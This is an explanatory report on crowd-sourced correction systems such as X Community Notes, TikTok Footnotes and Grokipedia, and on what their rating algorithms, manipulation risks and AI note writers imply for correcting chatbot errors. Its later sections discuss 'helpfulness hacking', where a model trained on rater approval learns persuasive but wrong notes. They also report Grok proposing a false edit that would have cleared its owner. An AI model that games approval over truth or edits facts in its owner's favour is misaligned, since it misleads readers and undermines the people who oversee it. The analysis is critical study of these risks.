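Meta announced in January 2025 that a version of Community Notes would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States, and TikTok announced a pilot called Footnotes that April. By July 2025, TikTok had more than 80,000 contributors and Meta had 70,000. Meta's contributors had written around 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 6% of them, a slightly smaller share than X publishes. Meta requires every note to link to a source, which seems sensible because notes on X that cite a source are more than twice as likely to reach Helpful status. YouTube lets users write notes but pays outside reviewers to rate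 them. This avoids the shortage of volunteer raters, but it means YouTube has to choose the reviewers.

None of these companies publishes its data, so outsiders can't tell whether their notes are accurate or how many false posts they miss. Researchers would have the same problem with an AI developer that collected corrections in private.

### From posts to model errors

A late correction is more useful for an AI model than for a post. A post loses most of its audience within a day, so a note that takes 26 hours is nearly useless. But a model can keep making the same error for months, as GPT-Live-1 did with the letters in "seventeen". A correction that arrives after a week can still protect most of the people who would have seen the error, though it is too late for anyone who has already acted on it. The developer can also change the model, whereas X can only add a note below a post and hope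 that the author learns from it.

Bridging is harder to transfer. It works on X because many disagreements follow a political divide, and approval from both sides is good evidence that a note is more than partisan. In a disagreement about a drug dose, the divide might be between pharmacists and everyone else. If the four right-leaning raters in the example above were pharmacists and the 12 others were patients, the formula would rightly block a false correction that only the patients believed. But it would also block a true correction that only the pharmacists recognised, because it doesn't account for which group knows more. A developer would need separate evidence of the raters' expertise.

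The method also takes a lot of labour. X has collected about 880 ratings for every note it has displayed. A developer could ask a standing panel of volunteers to rate users' corrections to chatbot answers, after removing private details, but only for a tiny fraction of conversations. The volunteers would also not see their own note appear in public under someone else's false claim, which is one of the rewards of writing on X.

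Whether a developer needs the filter depends on how it will use the corrections. Among the posts that Grok judged true or false, about 71% of those that contributors had flagged as misleading were false, compared with about 80% of those with a displayed note. By this measure, waiting for opponents to agree raised precision by roughly nine percentage points but cut coverage of false posts from 25% to 7%. Errors in Grok's verdicts may hide part of the filter's benefit. Even so, a developer looking for faults to investigate would do better to read the unfiltered notes. The extra precision matters more for corrections that would change a model automatically, but an error rate of about one in five would still be high.

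## Bias and manipulation in crowd ratings

Nobody knows how many of the notes that X doesn't display are good, because X's data contain ratings but no independent assessment of each note. Truong and colleagues instead ran X's open-source code on invented notes and raters. They knew whether each note was good, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

### Twenty thousand simulated notes

Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters, giving each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. The raters rated notes by the formula that X's algorithm assumes, with some random noise. A note counted as helpful if its true values met X's basic display rule. The algorithm received only the ratings and estimated the other values from them.

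The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, an average of 92 per note. The ratings were spread as unevenly as they are on X. For comparison, the researchers ran a small ideal case in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. They measured four kinds of error.

| Error rate | Meaning | Everyone rates everything | Realistic, sparse ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
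| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that go unpublished | 1.3% | Above 40%, and over 80% at worst |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 7.0% | Almost 80% at worst |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 2.7% | Rarely above 20% |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 0.5% | Rarely above 20% |

Suppression lowers coverage and pollution lowers precision. Infiltration and waste can be low even when suppression and pollution are high, because most notes are unhelpful. Suppose 250 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the algorithm publishes 125 helpful notes and 75 unhelpful ones. Infiltration is 10% and waste is about 16%, but half the helpful notes are unpublished and more than a third of the published notes are unhelpful.

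Truong and colleagues report suppression above 40% in every condition with sparse ratings, though in their discussion they give 30% to 40% for ratings without polarisation or other bias. Sparse ratings may not explain the whole increase from 1.3% in the ideal case, because notes in the main simulations also varied twice as much in helpfulness.

Suppression was highest when raters differed widely in leniency, and pollution was highest when the notes were strongly polarised. Both rose when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side, and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side.

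The rates overstate how much some of these errors matter. Without polarisation or dishonest raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication. Many of the notes counted as pollution probably fell just short of the standard, or failed it only because their viewpoint was too far to one side.

### When some raters are dishonest

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who judged unhelpful notes honestly but marked down notes that were helpful enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, suppression and pollution both reached 100%. The algorithm published no helpful notes, and every note it did publish was unhelpful. The 12% figure is approximate because it comes from a single run at each setting.

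In another set of simulations, averaged over 100 runs, the bad raters marked down helpful notes from only one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. The proportion of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised raters were overall and which notes they preferred to rate.

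X's filter for unreliable raters keeps people only if at least two thirds of their ratings match the notes' final status. In the simulation, the filter caught almost all the uncoordinated bad raters while they were rare. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they had shifted the consensus, so their ratings no longer looked inaccurate and the filter stopped removing them.

The filter's failure can't be the whole explanation, however, because the results were much the same when the researchers switched the filter off. The bridging formula may be part of the cause. Bad raters consistently oppose everyone else on helpful notes, and the algorithm could treat this as a difference of viewpoint. It would then require their approval, just as it required approval from the four right-leaning raters in the previous section's example. This is a conjecture, but it fits the study's finding that the algorithm's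 estimates of notes' viewpoints became much less accurate once there were many bad raters.

### How far the simulation applies to X

Truong and colleagues calibrated their simulation with data from 1.15 million raters, 12% of whom would be about 138,000 people. Few campaigns could recruit that many. But the simulation spread bad raters at random across all notes, whereas real campaigns concentrate on particular posts, so we can't use the percentage to estimate how many people it would take to affect one note.

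The simulation may also leave out some of X's defences. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists several parts of the deployed system beyond the core formula, including separate models for topics and groups of users, a minimum number of net helpful ratings, and filters based on the tags that raters attach. Truong and colleagues judged publication by the core rule, so the full system might perform better. But unlike real people, their simulated raters fit the algorithm's assumptions exactly. They describe their simulation as the most basic test the algorithm should pass.

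Real data also suggest that suppression is high. Truong and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, on election disinformation. The report found that X displayed no note on 74% of the misleading posts for which contributors had written an accurate one.

Jay Baxter originally led the machine-learning work on Community Notes, according to an interview with the team, *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues). He has argued that incorrect notes are rare and that the system corrects them, because they attract attention, raters quickly mark them unhelpful, and X stops showing them. This is a general defence of the system rather than a response to the simulation. It covers false notes that appear but offers no remedy for true notes that X never displays, because few people will notice that they are missing.

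### Notes that lose their status

The process that removes false notes can also remove true ones. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost Helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear, while those on posts about the economy or science were less likely to.

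The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note appeared on X, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most new ratings were favourable, but people whose past ratings tended to conflict with the note writer's became more negative, especially toward the notes that later disappeared. These people supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without their ratings, estimated helpfulness rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

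Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised rating, rather than poor quality, explains much of the loss. The evidence for polarisation is good, but it is less clear that the lost notes deserved to stay. Leaving out a note's opponents will usually raise its score, whether or not they are right. Some notes also reach the threshold through a chance run of favourable early ratings and would fall back even if raters were unbiased. Chuai and colleagues had no independent assessment of each note, and they acknowledge that they can't separate sincere disagreement from coordinated manipulation.

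Some accounts organise their followers to vote notes down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that reached Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The account whose post it corrected, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. After about a day the note had lost its status. The timing suggests the appeal contributed, but it doesn't show how many subscribers acted or whether the note would have disappeared anyway. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

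### The influence of very active raters

A small number of people can also have a large influence by rating a lot. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, examined 184 million ratings submitted by about 1.3 million people up to December 2025. About 20% of the raters supplied 80% of the ratings.

In a rerun of X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, no longer qualified for display. Another 7,768 notes lost the status "Not Helpful", which makes X hide a note from other contributors unless they choose to open it. When the 10,000 most active raters, about 0.8% of the total, were removed, only 69% of the notes that had this status before or after the removal had it both times.

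Ten people could affect thousands of notes, but the study doesn't show that they used this influence badly. It doesn't compare removing their ratings with removing an equal number of random ratings, which would also push some borderline notes over or under the threshold. The study also let the algorithm rescore old notes, whereas X normally locks a note's status after two weeks, so fewer notes would change in practice.

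Nudo and colleagues also found that the most active raters were more polarised than the rest and leaned more Republican. They inferred people's politics from ratings of notes on posts by known Democrats and Republicans. Approving a note that called a Democrat's post misleading, for example, counted as a sign of Republican leaning. By this measure, a rater who approves true corrections will look partisan if one party's posts need correcting more often. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the active raters were biased, but it makes it less likely that they were a balanced sample of users.

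### More than one kind of disagreement

Even with a balanced group of raters, the algorithm has to account for the disagreements that matter. X gives each person a single number for their viewpoint. Two people can vote for the same party while one trusts public health agencies and the other doesn't. If they have the same number, the algorithm won't treat their agreement about a vaccine note as agreement between people with different viewpoints.

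Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis of disagreement is enough to describe raters' viewpoints. They fitted versions of X's core model to the public ratings and predicted ratings they had held back. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axes, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis clearly improved the predictions, but the third added almost nothing.

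The main axis roughly matches the left-right political divide. The researchers interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine were furthest out on it. To check whether it only reflected those topics, they estimated raters' positions from their ratings of notes on other subjects. Using two axes instead of one considerably improved predictions about COVID and Ukraine notes. The test doesn't prove that the second axis measures trust in institutions, and the researchers acknowledge that it may partly reflect region or language.

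Among notes that barely divided people politically and had at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the trust axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A two-axis algorithm would not get the unpublished notes in this last group published under X's current rule, because the group's helpfulness scores were similarly low in the one-axis and two-axis versions. Some of these notes may simply have been less helpful. However, the one-axis version loses the information that people at one end of the trust axis liked them.

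Adding an axis would therefore require X to decide what counts as agreement. If a note needed support from raters at both ends of both axes, X would publish fewer notes than it does now. If agreement across either axis were enough, it would publish more, including some that one political side rejects.

Some notes get too few ratings to be published. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes in the data were in Greek script, and they received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the publication rate for Greek notes rose to 11.7%, which suggests that the main problem was a shortage of raters. An AI developer would probably face the same shortage for errors in languages that few of its users speak.

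### Rewards for agreeing

Community Notes introduced its rule that raters must match enough outcomes before they can write notes in September 2022. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this rewards people for predicting the outcome rather than saying what they think. In their model, a person's rating is

w × own judgement + (1 − w) × expected outcome,

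where w is lower on controversial notes because people have more reason to conform. Suppose someone thinks a note is fully helpful (1) but expects it to end up at 0.2. With w at 0.7 they will give it 0.76, and with w at 0.4 only 0.52. If many people do this, the ratings will partly measure what everyone expected everyone else to say. The independence that Condorcet's theorem requires is then lost even if nobody coordinates.

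The data are consistent with some conformity. After the change, raters with the less common viewpoint moved closer to the centre on average, from 0.52 to 0.41 on the algorithm's scale. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

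But the link between viewpoint and ratings would also weaken if the reward made people judge notes more fairly, as X would hope. The study can't distinguish conformity from fairness, because it has no independent measure of which notes were right. X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time and opened the programme to the wider public soon afterwards, so the reward may not have caused every change. The shift away from controversial notes is more worrying, since opposing views are most needed on those notes.

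Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their leniency and viewpoint, instead of by how often they match the outcome, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. In a test on X's data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

### Giving more weight to better raters

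Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the most predictable raters may be the worst judges. Someone who always backs their own side is easy to predict, and so is someone who marks every note helpful. When they weighted raters by predictability using X's data, ideologically extreme raters received more weight than moderates.

Their alternative is to give more weight to people whose ratings depend on the quality of the note. They add one number to X's formula for each rater, so that the predicted rating becomes

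r = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where ρᵤ is the rater's sensitivity to quality and the other terms are the same as before. X's present formula treats ρᵤ as 1 for everyone. A person whose ratings depend only on politics, or on nothing in particular, should have a value near 0.

To estimate a note's helpfulness, the method first subtracts from each rating the parts due to leniency and shared viewpoint. Call what remains d. X's core model essentially takes the average of d over all the raters, while the new method calculates

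iₙ = Σ(ρᵤ × d) / (Σρᵤ² + λ),

where λ is a small constant that limits the influence of sparse data. Suppose two raters with a sensitivity of 1.2 each have a d of 0.6, and a third with a sensitivity of 0.5 has a d of −0.6. Ignoring λ, the plain average is 0.2 and the weighted estimate is 0.36, so the note's score depends less on the careless rater.

The method estimates sensitivity by comparing each person's ratings with the estimated helpfulness of all the notes they have rated, so it needs no outside verdicts. Goyal and colleagues tested it on 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. They split each rater's history in half at random and estimated sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. The trait therefore seems real but hard to measure in occasional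 raters, and most chatbot users who give feedback would be occasional raters.

For notes that eventually attracted at least 200 ratings, the new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than X's core model to reach the same accuracy. That could let X display corrections sooner. But "accuracy" here means closeness to the same method's own later estimate, so the test shows that scores stabilize faster without showing that they are correct. In a simulation with known answers, the new method's error was about 26% lower when 30% of raters were bad and 6% lower when all were good. Every simulated rater was either sensitive to quality or completely insensitive to it, which favored the method.

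The researchers also added coordinated hostile ratings to the real data. The new method reduced the resulting movement in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the attack. Those percentages are based on squared movement, which makes the improvement look larger. In the biggest attack, the typical shift fell from about 0.57 standard deviations to 0.48. That is a worthwhile gain, but most of the shift remained, and the test doesn't show how many notes would have kept their place on X.

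Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate their sensitivity scores, and that a coordinated group can shift the helpfulness estimates that the method judges everyone against. The method therefore still relies on a kind of consensus, adjusted for politics. A pharmacist who correctly rejects a popular note would gain influence only if other raters eventually agreed.

### Trust and contested errors

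If X stopped requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree, it could publish more true notes on divisive subjects, but it would probably lose some of the trust that makes people accept a correction. Nudo and colleagues cite research in which people across the political spectrum found community notes more trustworthy than labels from professional fact-checkers. That research compares notes with labels, so it doesn't show how much of the trust comes from the agreement requirement. But people probably trust a note more when they know their own side helped approve it.

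However, a group can block a correction by continuing to believe the error. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, X had published 27.2% of notes about scams, which people on both sides want to expose, but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. They also cite a study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that the system systematically leaves too much polarising content uncorrected around elections. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, treats this as a general problem for decentralised fact-checking.

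A chatbot developer who required the same kind of agreement would fix a wrong opening time or tax deadline more readily than a false claim about vaccines. Weighting raters better can reduce noise, but it can't produce agreement where people sincerely disagree. Chuai and colleagues suggest that experts take the lead on high-stakes or politically charged content. That would probably correct more contested errors, but people who distrust experts would have less reason to accept the corrections.

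## Crowds correcting text written by AI

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. Volunteers who had previously judged only other people's notes now also rate and correct factual claims by AI models. Indicator found that by May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing just over half of the displayed notes. This is the closest thing to a large public test of whether a crowd can correct a deployed model. The conditions are better than most chatbot developers could expect, because many people can judge the same text and most of them have practice.

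### Revising a draft

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every such note up to May 5. The notes went through 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and received 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

The process starts when an experienced note writer flags a post. Grok then drafts a note using the post, its comments, any images or video, and any existing notes. Automatic checks reject drafts that aren't in English, look like spam, or score badly on a language model's estimate of their accuracy. If a draft is rejected, the system tries again, up to ten times. Contributors then rate the draft as they would any other note, and can add a suggestion in their own words.

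People propose corrections, an AI system decides which to adopt, and people judge the result. Once the draft has five ratings, X's algorithm can score it. The AI system then checks whether the story has changed, whether any suggestions should be included, and whether a new version would differ enough to be worth publishing. It fairly readily replaces a note rated unhelpful, but changes one with Helpful status only for a strong reason, such as an error. Contributors learn whether the system accepted their suggestions, and the note locks after two weeks without a change.

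De and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the suggestions by intent. Its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.78 and 0.85).

| Kind of suggestion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges a claim in the note | The full clip shows that she was talking about Israel | 40.1% |
| Comments on policy or on whether the post needs a note | "Note not needed" | 21.4% |
| Adds or requests context | Explain the difference between net worth and cash | 15.7% |
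| Criticises a source | Wikipedia isn't reliable enough | 7.3% |
| Makes a value judgment | Accuses the note of defending a criminal | 6.7% |
| Objects to AI notes | "Stop doing AI notes" | 4.8% |
| Edits the wording or layout | Put the sources on a new line | 4.1% |

To see which suggestions were adopted, the researchers had Grok compare each version with the next. By Grok's count, the new versions included 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the edits to wording, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the value judgments. The process seems to filter out insults and act on specific complaints, as a developer would want.

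However, 48.8% of the suggestions contained no link, name, date or other detail that anyone could check. Some of them may still have been true, since people with first-hand knowledge don't always have a link to prove it. The researchers also didn't check whether the adopted suggestions were correct, so the adoption rates measure how persuasive or convenient suggestions were to the AI system, which may differ from how accurate they were.

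### Whether the revisions helped

The final versions of collaborative notes scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first versions, and the best versions scored higher still. Scores often fell as well as rose between versions. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three, and De and colleagues conclude that sustained revision improves notes.

Some of that gain would appear even if the text never improved. The best of seven noisy scores will usually beat the first. The system also replaces low-scoring drafts most readily, and a draft that scored low through bad luck will tend to be followed by one that scores higher. In the researchers' regression, a draft that scored 0.1 lower gained about 0.067 more at the next revision. We would expect this if worse drafts have more room to improve, but also if their low scores were partly bad luck.

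The regression covers 285 revisions in which the system adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. Revisions that adopted a challenge to a claim gained 0.085 more than other revisions, a useful amount given that a note needs a score of about 0.4 to be displayed. The estimates for policy comments (0.086) and wording edits (0.081) are practically the same, although De and colleagues single out challenges to claims as having the greatest effect. Suggestions with links did no better than those without. Suggestions from very active raters were associated with larger gains (0.037), and suggestions from strongly partisan raters with smaller gains (−0.034).

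Because all 285 revisions used a human suggestion, the regression can't show how much Grok would have improved the notes without help. X could find out by having Grok revise a random half of the drafts without seeing the suggestions.

### Too few raters

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone over the same period. X counts each version of a collaborative note as a separate note, which could lower the 1.8% figure. But even if every version that reached Helpful status had been on a different post, only about 3% of the posts with collaborative notes would have received a Helpful one.

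A shortage of ratings probably explains much of this. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach Helpful status, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. More than half of the collaborative notes therefore had almost no chance of being displayed, however good they were.

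Revision makes the shortage worse because each new version starts with no ratings. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second, and 21.7% for the fifth. The people who take part had also submitted more ratings than the raters of other notes, an average of 936 each compared with 252, and were more polarised, so they resemble the hyperactive minority that Nudo and colleagues described.

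De and colleagues suggest carrying old ratings forward, using the people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's ratings would have changed. For example, if eight of 20 raters return and rate the new version 0.2 higher on average, the system could add 0.2 to the ratings of the other 12. This seems worth trying, though people may be more likely to return when the system has adopted their own suggestion, and their ratings would then be too generous. Chatbot developers face a similar problem at every update, since complaints about the old model may not apply to the new one.

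Collaborative notes reached many posts that had no other kind of note (76.5% of the 10,600). These posts may have been harder to check or less widely seen, which would also help explain the low success rate.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

AI models that write notes without this back-and-forth have done much better. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, and a small OpenAI model to decide whether a post needed a note and write it. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

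Human notes reached Helpful status more often than AI notes (18.02% against 13.07%), but the conditions favored the human notes. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes also had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes, and X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

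Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings, where the number of ratings a note received matters much less. Their model allowed for differences between notes and between raters, and estimated how much higher people rated AI notes depending on their viewpoint f, which is negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI advantage was

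0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f².

Centrists rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which averaged about 0.79. The advantage was still 0.10 at a viewpoint of −0.5, but only 0.01 at +0.5, and beyond about +0.55 the formula gives human notes the higher rating. So AI notes did better on average among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, but probably not among people far to the right.

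The second correction kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people rated all the notes being compared. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. Rescored on these ratings, AI notes averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and human notes 0.18. The share reaching Helpful status was 2.40% for AI notes and 1.89% for human notes, not a significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the AI note and 13.2% favoured the human note.

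The advantage is real but small, and the tags raters attach to their ratings suggest where it comes from. Raters more often credited AI notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). They marked the two kinds "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). They were also much more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

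*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, uses a wider count and shows a bigger lead for AI. It covers the 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 18.0% reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI notes also took fewer ratings for each note displayed, 304 compared with 908 for human notes.

These figures overstate how much better the AI notes were. In 17.6% of the human notes, the writer defended the post as not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Without them, about 10.8% of human notes would have reached Helpful status. The AI accounts also worked from lists of posts that users had flagged, where notes are more likely to be rated Helpful. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer chose, human notes reached Helpful status 18% of the time, about twice their usual rate. Much of the AI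 notes' advantage may therefore come from the choice of posts.

R Street Institute also estimates that 7,040 AI notes had too few ratings for a verdict, and that 6,193 of them would have reached Helpful status with enough raters. The estimate assumes that these notes were as good as the ones people chose to rate, which seems optimistic. When raters in this data marked an AI note unhelpful, they most often objected that it wasn't needed (50.6% of such ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes). For example, one AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but failed to recognize that the post was a joke.

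### Training a writer on the crowd's ratings

An AI writer can also learn from the ratings. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025), which X employees co-wrote, proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model first learns to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. X's scoring formula then converts the predicted ratings into the draft's expected helpfulness, which serves as the reward for training the writer.

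Suppose the reward model predicts that left-leaning raters would give draft A a 1 and right-leaning raters would give it a 0.2, while both sides would give draft B a 0.75. The average rating is then 0.6 for A and 0.75 for B. If raters' average tendency to approve notes is 0.2, as in the earlier example, A's expected helpfulness is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and B's is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, so training pushes the writer toward notes like B. This is better than rewarding whatever pleases the larger side, but the calculation doesn't measure whether either draft is true.

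Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model that maximises approval could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. Stronger models could assemble convincing evidence for almost anything. They also expected such a model to settle on a bland style, and suggested rewarding novelty as well as approval. To help raters resist persuasion, they proposed having one AI attack a note while another defends it. That idea comes from research on scalable oversight, but in the DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, two opposing AI arguments did little to improve people's accuracy.

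By 2026 X had built a system along these lines, the Community Writer. One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of Grok that the company trained on Community Notes data to produce notes people will find helpful. Miller and colleagues describe this training only in outline, but explain the rest of the system in detail:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, and the system drops most of the others.
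2. CN Grok and a standard version of Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each, or decline to write.
3. A separate model, trained on past ratings, picks each writer's best draft.
4. Several filters reject weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve the note, and another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third checks screenshots of the sources against any image or video in the post.
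5. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

X's rules give all AI writers the same incentive to raise their hit rate, which is a writer's helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes. A hit rate of 10% allows a writer 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, while using only 22% of ratings. Per rating, it produced nearly four times as many displayed notes as all other writers combined. When it and someone else both proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. The number of notes displayed per day, by people and AI together, rose 86% in the year after AI writers joined. These are large improvements, given how few raters there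 are and how much speed matters.

DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that six accounts running X's Community Writer wrote over 90% of AI notes in September, and 55% of all notes with Helpful status. Outsiders hadn't known that X was behind so many of the notes. In May, Indicator had described the leading AI contributors as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the six accounts' notes succeeded, a rate similar to other leading bots' but lower than some prolific human writers'. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as its rivals, but X doesn't have to pay for access to Grok or to its own data.

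### Approval and accuracy

X trained CN Grok on raters' approval, filters its drafts by predicted approval, deletes notes that aren't winning approval, and measures success by the number approved. X's own staff did the evaluation, which includes no independent check of whether the notes are true. The staff cite the study of COVID-19 vaccine notes that found 97% entirely accurate, but those notes date from 2023, before anyone had trained a model to earn raters' approval.

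There is no direct evidence that CN Grok has learned to please raters at the expense of accuracy, but Li and Bakker's results show how it could happen. Their AI writer wasn't trained on ratings, yet its sources and tone earned it better ratings even though raters found it incorrect no less often. Training on approval would strengthen whatever earns approval, and laboratory experiments have produced models that manipulate the people who rate them.

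The best argument in X's favour is that people still decide what appears. An AI note is published only after raters who usually disagree have approved it, and anyone enrolled as a writer can propose a better one. Raters do stop some errors, such as the false draft about the Boston protest, which they never approved. The bot that wrote it, Zesty Walnut Grackle, was one of the programme's top contributors, according to CJR. The raters' check matters because a bot with a good approval record can evidently still make serious mistakes.

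Raters can choose only from the notes that the models submit. In June the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were displayed. Some of the discarded drafts repeated earlier notes, and many were probably bad. Others may have been true but likely to divide raters, and a filter that predicts approval would remove those before anyone saw them. This saves raters' time but makes the system more cautious on contested subjects, where coverage was already poorest.

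More AI notes have not solved that problem. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that in an October count by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, 93.1% of false claims about the US midterms carried no note. Without a similar count from before AI writers joined, we can't tell from this one whether they improved or worsened coverage. They probably helped a little, because in R Street's data 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones.

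Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, built an AI writer for election rumours and describes its difficulties in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Human and AI writers both submitted notes on claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, but none of the notes passed. Her bot also has trouble getting evidence because many state and local government sites block automated visitors. An election official may explain an incident on Facebook, but the bot has to wait for a journalist to repeat it elsewhere. A local resident could supply the missing fact immediately if the system allowed it.

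X publishes all its notes, so outside experts could settle much of the uncertainty about accuracy by checking a random sample of the notes CN Grok wrote, as doctors did with the vaccine notes. Ideally, they would also check some drafts that the filters rejected, which only X could provide.

### Grokipedia, where the AI judges

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, reverses these roles. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025. Readers can highlight a passage, propose a change and cite sources, and Grok decides whether to accept the change. Other readers don't vote on it.

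In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage (2026) recounts that his Grokipedia entry described articles that didn't exist and disputes that had never happened. A reader sent Savage's blog post listing the errors to Grok, the reviewer. Grok rejected the request as too vague and called the post self-published and possibly biased.

The reader tried again, challenging only the claim that a critic had accused Savage of misquoting a plea agreement in an article dated July 30, 2020. This time the request included a Justice Department press release showing that the agreement dated from August 19. Grok deleted the claim and now described the same blog post as a reliable source.

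Grok's caution was reasonable, since people often want to remove true but embarrassing facts about themselves. But newspapers don't report that an invented event didn't happen. Savage could disprove this claim only because it included an impossible date. A reviewer that requires published evidence will handle wrong dates well but do badly with pure inventions and facts that only the user knows. It would be fairer to ask both the user and the model for evidence, and to delete the claim if neither has any.

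CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that Grok approved 70% of the changes suggested by people and about two-thirds of those it suggested itself. By then, its own suggestions made up more than three-quarters of the total. In one, Grok proposed saying that Musk had never been mentioned in the files on Jeffrey Epstein, a day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times. The approval figures don't show how many of the accepted changes were true, because they measure only the reviewer's opinion.

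Readers also don't spread their corrections evenly. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared 845 pages that people had edited on both sites in the first weeks. Wikipedia's editors concentrated on people in the news, and Grokipedia's on Musk, his companies and long-running controversies such as climate change. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that thirteen people later accounted for 42.6% of all human suggestions. A developer who used the number of corrections to locate errors would mostly learn which topics a few enthusiasts cared about.

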